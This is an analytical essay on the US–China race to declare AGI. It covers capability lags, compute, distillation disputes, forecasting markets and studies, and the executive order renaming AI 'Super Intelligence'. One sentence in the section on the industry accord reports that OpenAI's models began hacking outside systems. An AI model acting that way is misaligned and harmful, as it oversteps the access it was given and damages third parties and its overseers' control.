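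The 3% figure also appeared while Chinese commentators were worrying about the opposite trend. 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the top ten models on several leaderboards were almost all American during the two months before K3.1 Pro. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that Chinese models lagged by two to three months, or about one generation. Four to six months is probably a fairer estimate for the best Chinese models released in 2026, with a wider gap on some private tests.

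### Computing power, money and talent

The American advantage in computing power is much larger than the advantage in scores. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts it at around ten to one and says it translates into a lead of about seven months. Epoch has estimated the total arithmetic operations that went into training some models of 2025, although it labels all but the last of these figures speculative:

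- Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI: 5 × 10²⁶
- GPT-5: 6.6 × 10²⁵
- Alibaba's Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10²⁵
- Kimi K2 Thinking: 4.2 × 10²⁴

If these estimates are roughly right, xAI used about 120 times as much computing power as Moonshot for a model that scored 2.4 points higher in the same dataset, a gap of about two months. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with around an eighth of the computing power. More chips clearly help, but how a company uses them also matters a great deal.

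Chinese developers still regard chips as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that American limits on computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from that month into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. If those delays happen, the lag could grow in 2027 even if Chinese researchers otherwise keep up. Chinese developers are also trying to get more out of domestic chips. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark for using AI to write the low-level programs that run on Huawei's Ascend processors.

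The United States also has more money for AI. Four American companies plan to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, almost 90 times DeepSeek's $7.35 billion funding round. The figures are not directly comparable, since they set a year's spending by four very large companies against one start-up's fundraising.

Talent is harder to measure. The Associated Press notes that the United States has led for years in AI research and citations. Moonshot, a Chinese company, attributes K3's gains to its own work on the model's architecture and training method. A company that only copied others' methods would be unlikely to get so close to American models with so little computing power, which suggests that China's main shortage is not skilled researchers.

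### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many prompts and trains its own model on them. This is usually much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently, so it can shorten a lag considerably. It is less useful for taking the lead, because the developer needs a better model to copy. If Chinese progress depended mainly on distillation, China could follow very closely but would rarely reach a new capability first. An American company that kept its best system internal would prevent rivals from distilling it, and the lag would probably widen.

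The US government accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation". 佘 reports that in the autumn of 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA took action, Anthropic repeated its complaints, and OpenAI published its first report on countering distillation. Moonshot denies that K3 is a copy and credits original changes to the architecture.

*Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), a China Daily editorial, makes the counter-accusation that Washington portrays China as a threat to American AI infrastructure while leaving American companies free to distil Chinese open-weight models. This is a weaker charge than Washington's, since developers who publish a model's weights generally expect others to build on them. Distillation is also a normal industry technique, and *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that an American industry letter urged policymakers not to confuse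 it with unlawful extraction of a model.

In the autumn, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and Chinese companies then released no flagship models for two months, which critics took as proof that they had relied on copying. K3.1 Pro then gained 11 points with the defences in place, which 佘 considers the clearest counterexample. The gain shows that Moonshot can improve without easy access to Claude, but earlier models may still have benefited from distillation, and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected before the defences went up. Copying may not explain the gain at all, since 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！* reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

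### Why the top public model may not be the best one

A country could be first without topping any public ranking, because rankings leave out unreleased models and companies may weaken a model before releasing it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and the Chinese commerce ministry's talks about overseas access also covered unreleased models. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

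Developers can also tune models for well-known tests, and they choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* still states that K3 trails both models overall.

Less familiar tests give mixed evidence. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports results on sudo L7, a set of 60 tasks that require the judgement of a very senior software engineer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 45.6%, while K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max each scored 16.7%. This gap looks much larger than three points on an index. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, so the test separates Anthropic and OpenAI from everyone else more than it separates the United States from China.

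Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), however, reports that Moonshot's K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work, with a rating of 1543 against 1574. Moonshot could not have trained on those tasks because the dataset is fully private, so test-tuning can explain at most part of China's apparent catch-up.

The two industries also have different aims. American companies sell access to closed models, as Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* explains, while many Chinese companies give their models' weights away. From late July until K3.1 Pro, Chinese developers released mostly "Flash" models, which put speed and low cost ahead of capability. This strategy has succeeded in attracting users. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, in the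 30 days to early October. Beijing could call that leadership even if China lacked the most capable system.

### An illustration of who might arrive first

A lead of a few months does not guarantee that the leader will reach AGI first, because nobody can predict either country's arrival date that accurately. A simple model illustrates how much this matters, but it is not a forecast.

Suppose the leader expects to arrive L months before the follower, and each country's actual date differs from its expected date by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of s months. The difference between the two dates then has a mean of L and a standard deviation of s√2, because the variances of independent errors add. The follower wins if that difference is negative, so its probability of arriving first is

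Φ(−L / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For three possible leads, this gives:

| Expected lead | Follower first if s = 6 months | Follower first if s = 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32% | 41% |
| 7 months | 20% | 34% |
| 12 months | 8% | 24% |

Forecasts of AGI still differ by years, so an error of 12 months is if anything too small. But assuming that the errors are independent probably overstates the follower's chances, because a published discovery speeds up both countries and distillation ties the follower's progress to the leader's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a follower seven months behind would reach AGI first only 12% of the time when s = 6 and 28% when s = 12.

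The model also treats the lead as fixed. The lead could grow quickly if AI systems began to improve themselves, since the first country to build such systems might then advance faster than the other. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it is getting closer to building them, and that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model, expects "self-evolution" to be the field's biggest trend. New chip controls could also lengthen the lead, while smuggling or better Chinese processors could shorten it.

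The model also treats each country as one company, although each has several competing to build AGI. The lead changes often. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after March 2023, but no later AI system in its analysis held it for even four months. The model also assumes that both countries are working toward the same definition of AGI. Even if all these assumptions held, the model would estimate only the odds of achieving AGI first, not of declaring it first.

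## Forecasts of who will be first and whether a government will say so

Forecasters have estimated when AGI will arrive, which company will build it, whether a government will run the project, and whether any government will claim success. Nobody seems to have run a forecast with many participants on whether Beijing or Washington will declare AGI first. The closest are a RAND question about declarations by any government and a tiny betting market with a misleading title.

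### Whether any government would declare AGI by July 2026

On 19 December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any national government would publicly declare by 31 July 2026 that its country had achieved AGI. An official representative had to make the claim in a speech, press release, government website or other public source that credible news coverage could confirm. The official could credit the government itself, a state body, or any organisation based in the country or affiliated with it. The deadline applied to the announcement, regardless of when the system was built. Official claims of "superintelligence", "advanced AI" or "transformative AI" counted only if they also used "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". RAND excluded plans, target dates, funding and regulations for AGI, as well as offhand remarks, statements officials made in a personal capacity, company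 claims and statements crediting another country.

Excluding "superintelligence" would matter much more now than it did then. The US executive branch has been under orders since September 2026 to call all AI "superintelligence", so a president might well announce "American superintelligence" and never say "AGI". Forecasters using RAND's wording would then have to answer No, even if every newspaper treated the speech as a declaration.

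In late January 2026, the crowd forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a declaration a 1% chance, the same as on 25 December. One participant had put it at 5%. No government appears to have made a qualifying statement before the deadline, and since one would have been world news, the right answer was almost certainly No. That outcome does little to show which forecast was better, because No was very likely under either.

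The AGI question probably drew a few dozen forecasters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 3,433 forecasters over seven seasons on its platform, which RAND has since closed, but single questions drew far fewer. The initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which opened on the same day as the AGI question, drew 67.

The AGI question's background note also mistakenly describes DeepMind's "Level 2 AGI" as performance equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's. In DeepMind's paper, that is Level 1, "Emerging", and Level 2, "Competent", is much more demanding. DeepMind had already placed chatbots at Level 1 in 2023, so a forecaster who relied on the note could have concluded that Level 2 AGI had existed for years. The error could not change the result, which depended only on what officials said, but it might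 have made a government claim look slightly easier to justify than it was.

### The market on China or the United States

Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* sounds like the right question. On Manifold, people bet play money, and a market's price serves as the crowd's estimate of a probability. In May 2026 the price was 60%.

That 60% is the market's estimate of the chance that either country will make an official public announcement of AGI by the end of 2030, so it doesn't show which is more likely to be first. The market resolves YES even if both announce on the same day, and NO only if neither announces by the deadline. A trader certain that an American company would announce in 2027 and a trader certain that Beijing would do so in 2029 should both bet YES.

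The announcement can also come from a major AI research organisation or an established technology company, and it counts even if scientists dispute it. A lenient judge could already have settled the market as YES based on what OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia said about GPT-6 Astra, while a strict one would treat their remarks as the opinions of two executives.

Only three people had bet on the market by December 2025, when the price was 55% and bets totaled 31 mana. By May the total was 39 mana, still from three traders, and the price was 60%, so about eight mana seems to have moved it by five points. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana. In June Accrue's *Albertito*, a page that tracks this creator's markets, still showed 60% and three traders. The price is best read as three people's guess about whether anyone in either country will claim AGI within several years.

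Markets on company claims have attracted somewhat more interest. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that the two biggest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during the following year. In May 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* put the chance of an announcement by the end of the year at 14% each for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and 12% for Google DeepMind. If the four decisions were independent, the chance of at least one announcement would be 1 − (0.86³ × 0.88), or 44%. If the companies would all announce together or not at all, it would be 14%. The actual chance is probably between the two, because a claim by one laboratory would put pressure on the others.

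RAND's 1% forecast covered about half a year, or roughly 2% a year. By these forecasts, OpenAI alone was six or seven times as likely to announce AGI as all governments combined. The comparison is rough because the forecasts come from different groups of forecasters, but a gap in that direction makes sense. A company can gain customers and investors from the claim, and it does not need a ministry to approve the wording.

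Even company claims have come more slowly than some people expected. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved No, as did a question on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release.

### Arrival dates

Metaculus has by far the largest crowds on when AGI will arrive. Its main question asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, and about 1,900 people have answered. A companion question about a "weakly general" system drops the robot and has easier tests. The forecasts moved a long way during 2026, as two readings of Metaculus and Metaculus show:

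| Metaculus question | June 2026 | Later in 2026 | Range in the later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | June 2028 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI | February 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The forecast date for general AI moved more than two years earlier within a few months. A government planning around the June figure would have had to redo its plans by winter. The newer forecast still has a range of more than eight years, many times longer than any estimate of how far China lags behind the United States.

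The Metaculus forecasts also don't fit together very well. The median forecast on a third question is that the first superintelligence will appear 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the September 2027 forecast for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's forecast for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up in this way, though, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence.

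Other forecasts from the past year or so span a wider period. Shane Legg of DeepMind had earlier given his "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of its arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Demis Hassabis, whose standard is much stricter, said in 2026 that he expected AGI within three years, having earlier expected it between 2030 and 2035. Participants in a survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. The survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 is older than all of these. Sarma and colleagues note that its median was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. They add that rewording the question without changing the definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

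*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports forecasts from LEAP, a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. The organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system and asked when more than half of the panel would agree that it exists, which is closer to asking when AGI will be recognised than when it will be achieved. Most of the experts expected that agreement before 2100, with a median date of 2050, about twenty years after Metaculus expects a general AI system. The gap suggests that many experts would disagree with a government that declared AGI around 2030, but it doesn't measure how long recognition would take, because the two forecasts used different definitions.

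Sarma and colleagues point out that there are no resolved AGI forecasts to check these dates against. Forecasters have predicted short-term measures of AI ability reasonably well. AI Futures Project found that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at why people misjudged the scores that AI models would reach on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Many respondents had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores to avoid scrutiny, and they overestimated that reluctance. This is one small case, and it concerns companies rather than governments, but someone who is sure a government would hide AGI for security reasons is making a similar argument and may be similarly wrong.

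### Who will build it

Metaculus also asks which organisation will develop AGI first. In November 2025, 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, according to Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). By June 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with 78 forecasters giving Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%.

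Those three American companies add up to 81%, which leaves at most 19% for all Chinese developers. China's share is lower if forecasters also gave some of the remainder to other American companies, such as xAI or Meta. This is probably the best crowd estimate of which country will reach AGI first, although the question wasn't about countries. It is slightly more favourable to the United States than the illustrative model in the previous section, in which a follower seven months behind had a chance of 20% or more.

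The question stays open until the end of 2075, so forecasters get little feedback and many will never learn their score. They have less reason to update their answers than they would on a question about next spring, so the figures may lag behind events.

Direct estimates for the two countries are rare and usually informal. An older forum post, *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, said the United States was probably much more likely than China to create transformative AI first, and put "70%" after the sentence. The number could mean the chance that America would be first or the writer's confidence that America was the favourite, which are quite different claims. The writer conceded this after a reader asked what the number referred to.

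Manifold's market *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?* is on whether China's party-state will adopt AGI as a goal, a step that would probably come well before a declaration. It resolves YES if the party-state has met at least three of five criteria by the end of 2026. Talk of AGI by a Chinese chief executive doesn't count unless party documents or senior leaders repeat it. That rule is sensible because Chinese companies and the state often use different language about AI.

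### Whether a government will run the project

A government that had built AGI itself would be in a much stronger position to declare it than one describing a company's product. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that the first AGI will come from a government project at only 11%, with 97 people answering, and the chance that it will come from a for-profit corporation at 87%. The government figure was 10% when 90 people had answered Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021). Metaculus forecasters do expect governments to try, with a median date of February 2028 for the launch of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes, although the range runs from July 2026 to 2033 and only 91 people have answered.

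The most careful work on the question comes from a workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney gathered six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had worked in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector arms of AI companies.

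The organisers asked about "AIR-10" rather than AGI because they considered the usual definitions of AGI too vague to forecast. AIR-10 is a system that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving AI algorithms. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which team produced them.

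Their strict definition of a government-led project required the US government to decide when training started and stopped, acquire the finished model, and control its use. The voluntary early access in Trump's June 2026 order would fall far short of this definition.

The three-hour workshop used a method called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants made private estimates, saw one another's numbers and reasons under pseudonyms, discussed them, and estimated again. The organisers averaged the final answers without requiring consensus.

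The average was 34% that a US government-led project would be first to build and acquire AIR-10, assuming that someone developed it first in the United States by the end of 2035. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also gave ranges for where an ideally informed forecaster's answer would lie, and these averaged 11% to 61%. By type of project, the estimates were:

| Form of US government-led project | Average estimate |
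|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised during the work | 4% |
| Company legally compelled to build it | 3% |

Rivalry with China was the most common reason for a higher forecast. Three participants thought a government project would become more likely if China seemed close to matching or passing the United States, and five thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Past innovations also supported higher forecasts. Of 35 American innovations that the organisers classified, the government led 78% of the megaprojects and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of the earlier advances in AI.

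On the other side, four participants expected the US government to prefer a supporting role, either on principle or because it lacked the expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise anything. Three said the government was more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it, which would not have counted. One doubted that officials would find AIR-10 very striking, since faster research is less dramatic than a new weapon.

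Anderson-Samways and Delaney found that the discussion changed few minds. Most participants raised their estimates after seeing the historical data, but only slightly, and their first answers predicted their last ones very closely. The 34% figure therefore seems to summarise what the eleven participants already believed. The organisers warn that evidence for the long-range accuracy of such methods is limited.

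The 34% also isn't directly comparable to the 11% on Metaculus. The workshop's figure is conditional on an American AIR-10 by 2035, while the Metaculus figure has no such condition, covers the whole world and defines a government project differently. Because of that condition, the workshop's figure also provides no information about China's chances.

A government project might make a declaration more likely, because it would give officials direct knowledge of the system and a national achievement to claim. But participants thought there was a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project. Multiplying that by 34% gives about a 16% chance of an American AIR-10 under military or intelligence control, and such an agency might keep it secret for months or years.

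Metaculus has a question on when a sitting US president will "make a declaration about AI" that meets a given criterion, but the criteria with published dates concern matters other than announcing AGI. Judging by their short labels, two are about responding to the theft of AI with force or sanctions, and another is about treating AI as a weapon of mass destruction. The median date for the sanctions declaration moved from January 2027 in September 2025 to September 2029 two months later. A few people can easily cause such a swing, and the question still had only 17 forecasters by June 2026.

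### Combining the estimates

The chance of a declaration depends on whether a country has a system that officials could plausibly call AGI, and on whether they would then make the claim. They might also make it without such a system. Writing S for the existence of a plausible system by the end of 2030 and D for a declaration by then, the total is:

P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S) + P(no S) × P(D given no S)

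The numbers below are illustrative. They are chosen to show the method, and nobody has forecast most of them.

| Illustrative input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible system exists by the end of 2030 | 60% | 45% |
| The government declares AGI if it does | 25% | 15% |
| The government declares AGI if it doesn't | 5% | 4% |
| **Chance of a declaration** | **17%** | **9%** |

For the United States, a claim about a plausible system contributes 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%, and a premature claim adds 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%. For China, the corresponding figures are 6.75% and 2.2%.

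On those estimates, if the two governments decide independently and each has an even chance of being first when both declare, the United States would declare first with a probability of about 16%, and China with 8%. In the remaining 76% of cases, neither government would declare AGI by the end of 2030. Assuming independence simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong, since either government might respond to the other's declaration with its own.

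The result depends more on political willingness than on technical progress. Raising the chance of a plausible American system from 60% to 90% would increase the chance of an American declaration from 17% to 23%. Doubling the government's willingness to announce, from 25% to 50%, would increase the chance of a declaration from 17% to 32%. Someone who accepts the loosest definitions of AGI would say that both countries already have a plausible system, and would only need to estimate each government's willingness to announce it.

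If American officials said "superintelligence" without "AGI" in half of their announcements, the chance of a declaration that counts under RAND's question rules would fall by half, to about 8% or 9%.

RAND's crowd forecasters would probably consider the illustrative numbers too high. They gave a 1% chance of a declaration in half a year, which at a constant rate implies about 8% over the four years to the end of 2030 for all governments together. The illustrative figure is 24% for China and the United States alone. Assuming a constant rate may understate the chance, because better systems would make a claim easier to defend. But only the RAND figure came from people forecasting declarations, which is a reason to lower the estimates of willingness.

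The forecasts with the most participants, on Metaculus, help only with the first row of the table. A median of November 2030 for a demanding test makes an estimate of 60% for a looser American standard seem reasonable. Hardly anyone has forecast the second row. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for policy, and one would help fill this gap: if a leading American or Chinese company formally claims AGI, will its government repeat the claim within 90 days? Forecasters would have an answer within 90 days of any such claim, and the rules could accept "superintelligence" and the Chinese terms as well as "AGI".

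## What the US government has said about AGI

Most official American statements about AI are claims to be ahead of China, and few mention AGI. The main exception came from a body that advises Congress but does not speak for the government.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to race to AGI and acquire it. The effort would include multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for supplies. The commission described AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every area of thought and outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part of that description is closer to superintelligence, so the commission left unclear which of two quite different goals it wanted to pursue.

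The commission's evidence about China was thin. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the report and found little evidence that Beijing had this goal. His criticism seems fair. Some Chinese companies had said they wanted to build AGI, but that is weak evidence of a state programme. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also suggests that a government might keep AGI secret at first, since Washington did not reveal that project until it had used the bomb.

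### Claims to be winning

The Trump administration described AI development as a race but did not make AGI the goal. Its July 2025 plan, *Winning the AI Race*, called for American dominance in AI and listed more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. The plan assumed that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. Officials could therefore cite data centres, exports and market share as evidence of success, whether or not anyone had built AGI.

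The Manhattan Project comparison came up again in November 2025, when Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with federal AI infrastructure. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) described it as an effort on that scale. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), places America in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. But the programme's purpose was scientific discovery, so it was not the AGI project the commission had asked for.

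The June 2026 order on advanced AI, which created the NSA's secret benchmark, is mostly about defending computer networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the order's tasks, and the earliest, due on 2 July, concern the security of military and intelligence systems. The policy statement in the Federal Register (2026) links this work to "our global AI dominance" and promises to protect American technology from theft by adversaries. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order would ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI innovation".

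On 30 June the White House chief of staff called the United States the "undisputed winner". Most analysts would have agreed that it was ahead, but "winner" implies that the contest is over. Just over two weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was about four months behind the American frontier.

An official can claim that the United States leads in AI without defining AGI, producing a system for testing or revealing anything secret. Officials can also easily repeat the claim whenever an American company releases a better model. These are good reasons for a government to prefer claiming a lead to declaring AGI, at least while the lead lasts.

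### How AI became "super intelligence"

Trump announced the new name for AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reported that Trump also promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. He thought "artificial" made it sound fake. He then asked his followers on his platform, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order telling agencies to use the name cites no other consultation.

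A week after the speech, he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order requires departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents.

The order's main justification is that the name "artificial intelligence", which the computer scientist John McCarthy used in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, no longer fits the technology. In a passage that Giella quotes, Trump wrote that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" then, and that frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. An accompanying fact sheet says the old name makes the tools sound like mere copies of human thinking. Trump's description is reasonable for the best models of 2026, but the new name covers much more than those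 models.

For now, the order defines super intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. It includes email spam filters, and it also includes every model DeepSeek has released, because it applies to systems from any country.

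The order does not change existing law. Statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until somebody amends them, according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients. The new name applies only to later documents, and only as far as the law permits. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects terminology to be the main difficulty for organisations that run AI governance programmes. Wiley points out that state laws and international standards still refer to AI, so a company could end up using a different term with the federal government than it uses elsewhere.

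### Did Trump declare an achievement?

The order would not have counted under the RAND question, which required the term "AGI" and closed on 31 July, two months before Trump signed it. But those rules were for resolving a forecast, and a foreign government might not care about them. A better test of whether the order declares AGI is whether it claims that American companies have built something that meets a standard.

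A reader in Beijing who knew the word "superintelligence" only from research papers could reasonably take Trump's use of it as a claim to have passed AGI. The word already meant a machine far beyond human ability when he adopted it, as Croxton (2026) explained to a defence readership in *'Super Intelligence'*. Trump then signed a formal document whose title inaugurates an era of superintelligence. The text credits "American innovators" and describes their systems as increasingly representing "a new era of Super Intelligence". Trump has since defended the phrase as a description, and in December he called it "a much more accurate term" than artificial intelligence.

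That reading is hard to sustain because the order's definition of super intelligence is broad enough to cover spam filters, which both the United States and China have had for decades. The order also doesn't name a system that reached a new level, give a date when one did, or include a test that a system could fail. Even its passage about a new era describes gradual change, with AI systems "increasingly" representing one as their capabilities improve. In *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) interpret "super intelligence" in the White House's documents as a broad name for AI.

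The order therefore renames a field. It is still boastful, probably intentionally, but nobody could check the boast against evidence because the order makes no specific claim about any particular system.

The new name makes a later declaration of AGI somewhat awkward. "Artificial general intelligence" contains the word Trump considers misleading, so officials have a reason to avoid it. To most people, AGI would also sound like a step down from the super intelligence that agencies have been announcing since September. A president who wanted to announce a real breakthrough would need either a third name or a long explanation. This is a reason to put the chance of a US declaration that uses the term "AGI" below the 17% in the earlier illustration.

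### The definition due in November

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until around 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. Kratsios also had to consider whether it should replace the current statutory definition of AI, and recommend how the executive branch should put it into effect.

No proposed definition appears to have become public by early December. A week after the deadline, Giella still gave the September wording and mentioned no draft. Kratsios may have missed the deadline or sent the president a draft without publishing it.

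Wiley expects the proposal to follow Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He presented super intelligence as a source of economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that might hold it back. The firm lists the laws that the change might affect, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the provisions that authorise AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

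That list makes a broad definition more likely than a strict one. If Kratsios replaced "artificial intelligence" in those laws with a term that covered only systems beyond human ability, much ordinary research could lose its legal basis. He could avoid the problem by keeping the old definition of AI and adding a separate, stricter one for super intelligence. But agencies would then need a way to decide which systems met the stricter standard, which they wouldn't need if the new definition simply repeated the current one. Their first finding that a system qualified would look very much like a declaration.

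Congress would have to agree in either case. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called on Congress to write the new terminology into law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, responded in December by guaranteeing that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general. He made an exception for the most advanced language models, if they approach or meet what he called "the high bar of super intelligence".

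Lieu was using the word in its older, stricter sense, so the executive branch and Congress may soon mean different things by it. Senator Bernie Sanders has already called for a ban on superintelligence. If a bill to ban it left the term undefined, an agency following the September order could interpret the ban as covering spam filters. The drafters could prevent this by defining the term, but they would have to settle much of the argument about tests that researchers have not resolved.

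### How officials use the new name

Agencies have mostly complied with the order, but many of their pages use both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". On its page for Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, the State Department calls the initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Helberg, the commissioner who warned about Chinese AGI in 2024, launched Pax Silica after joining the department. The Department of Energy announced Genesis Mission awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but Giella found "AI" in half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS).

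The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, has posted a notice that it is updating its communications. In October Trump called people who still say "AI" "the enemy", but Scribner (2026), in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!" The White House uses it*, pointed out that White House staff still used the term. The day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

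This suggests that American officials treat the two terms as synonyms. Foreign analysts who read only the headline of a press release could still be misled. If one of these agencies had a system that met the older definition, its announcement might look like all the others.

### The company accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he signed the order, Trump also hosted AI industry leaders at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

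The accord followed a series of safety failures. While the companies were in Washington, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility thanks to the president's leadership. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so it doesn't rule out stricter rules.

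The published accounts of the accord describe no procedure for deciding whether a system is AGI or for telling the government that one might be. Outside evaluators would probably be among the first to know, but their contracts with the companies that hired them would determine whether they could tell anyone.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" a few days later, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By December the administration was calling the group a task force, and Giella credited it with new guidance for companies on AI compliance.

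Clayton oversees the NSA and its benchmark, so he should be among the first officials to learn that a model has made an unusual jump. Intelligence chiefs generally prefer to keep such information secret. Bessent would have to worry about how an announcement would affect financial markets. Neither man has an obvious professional reason to rush an announcement, though Trump could make one without asking them.

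### What an American declaration would gain or cost

The strongest incentive to declare AGI is probably the credit it would bring the president. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and expects the technology to surpass the Industrial Revolution. On the morning of the order, he also unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services.

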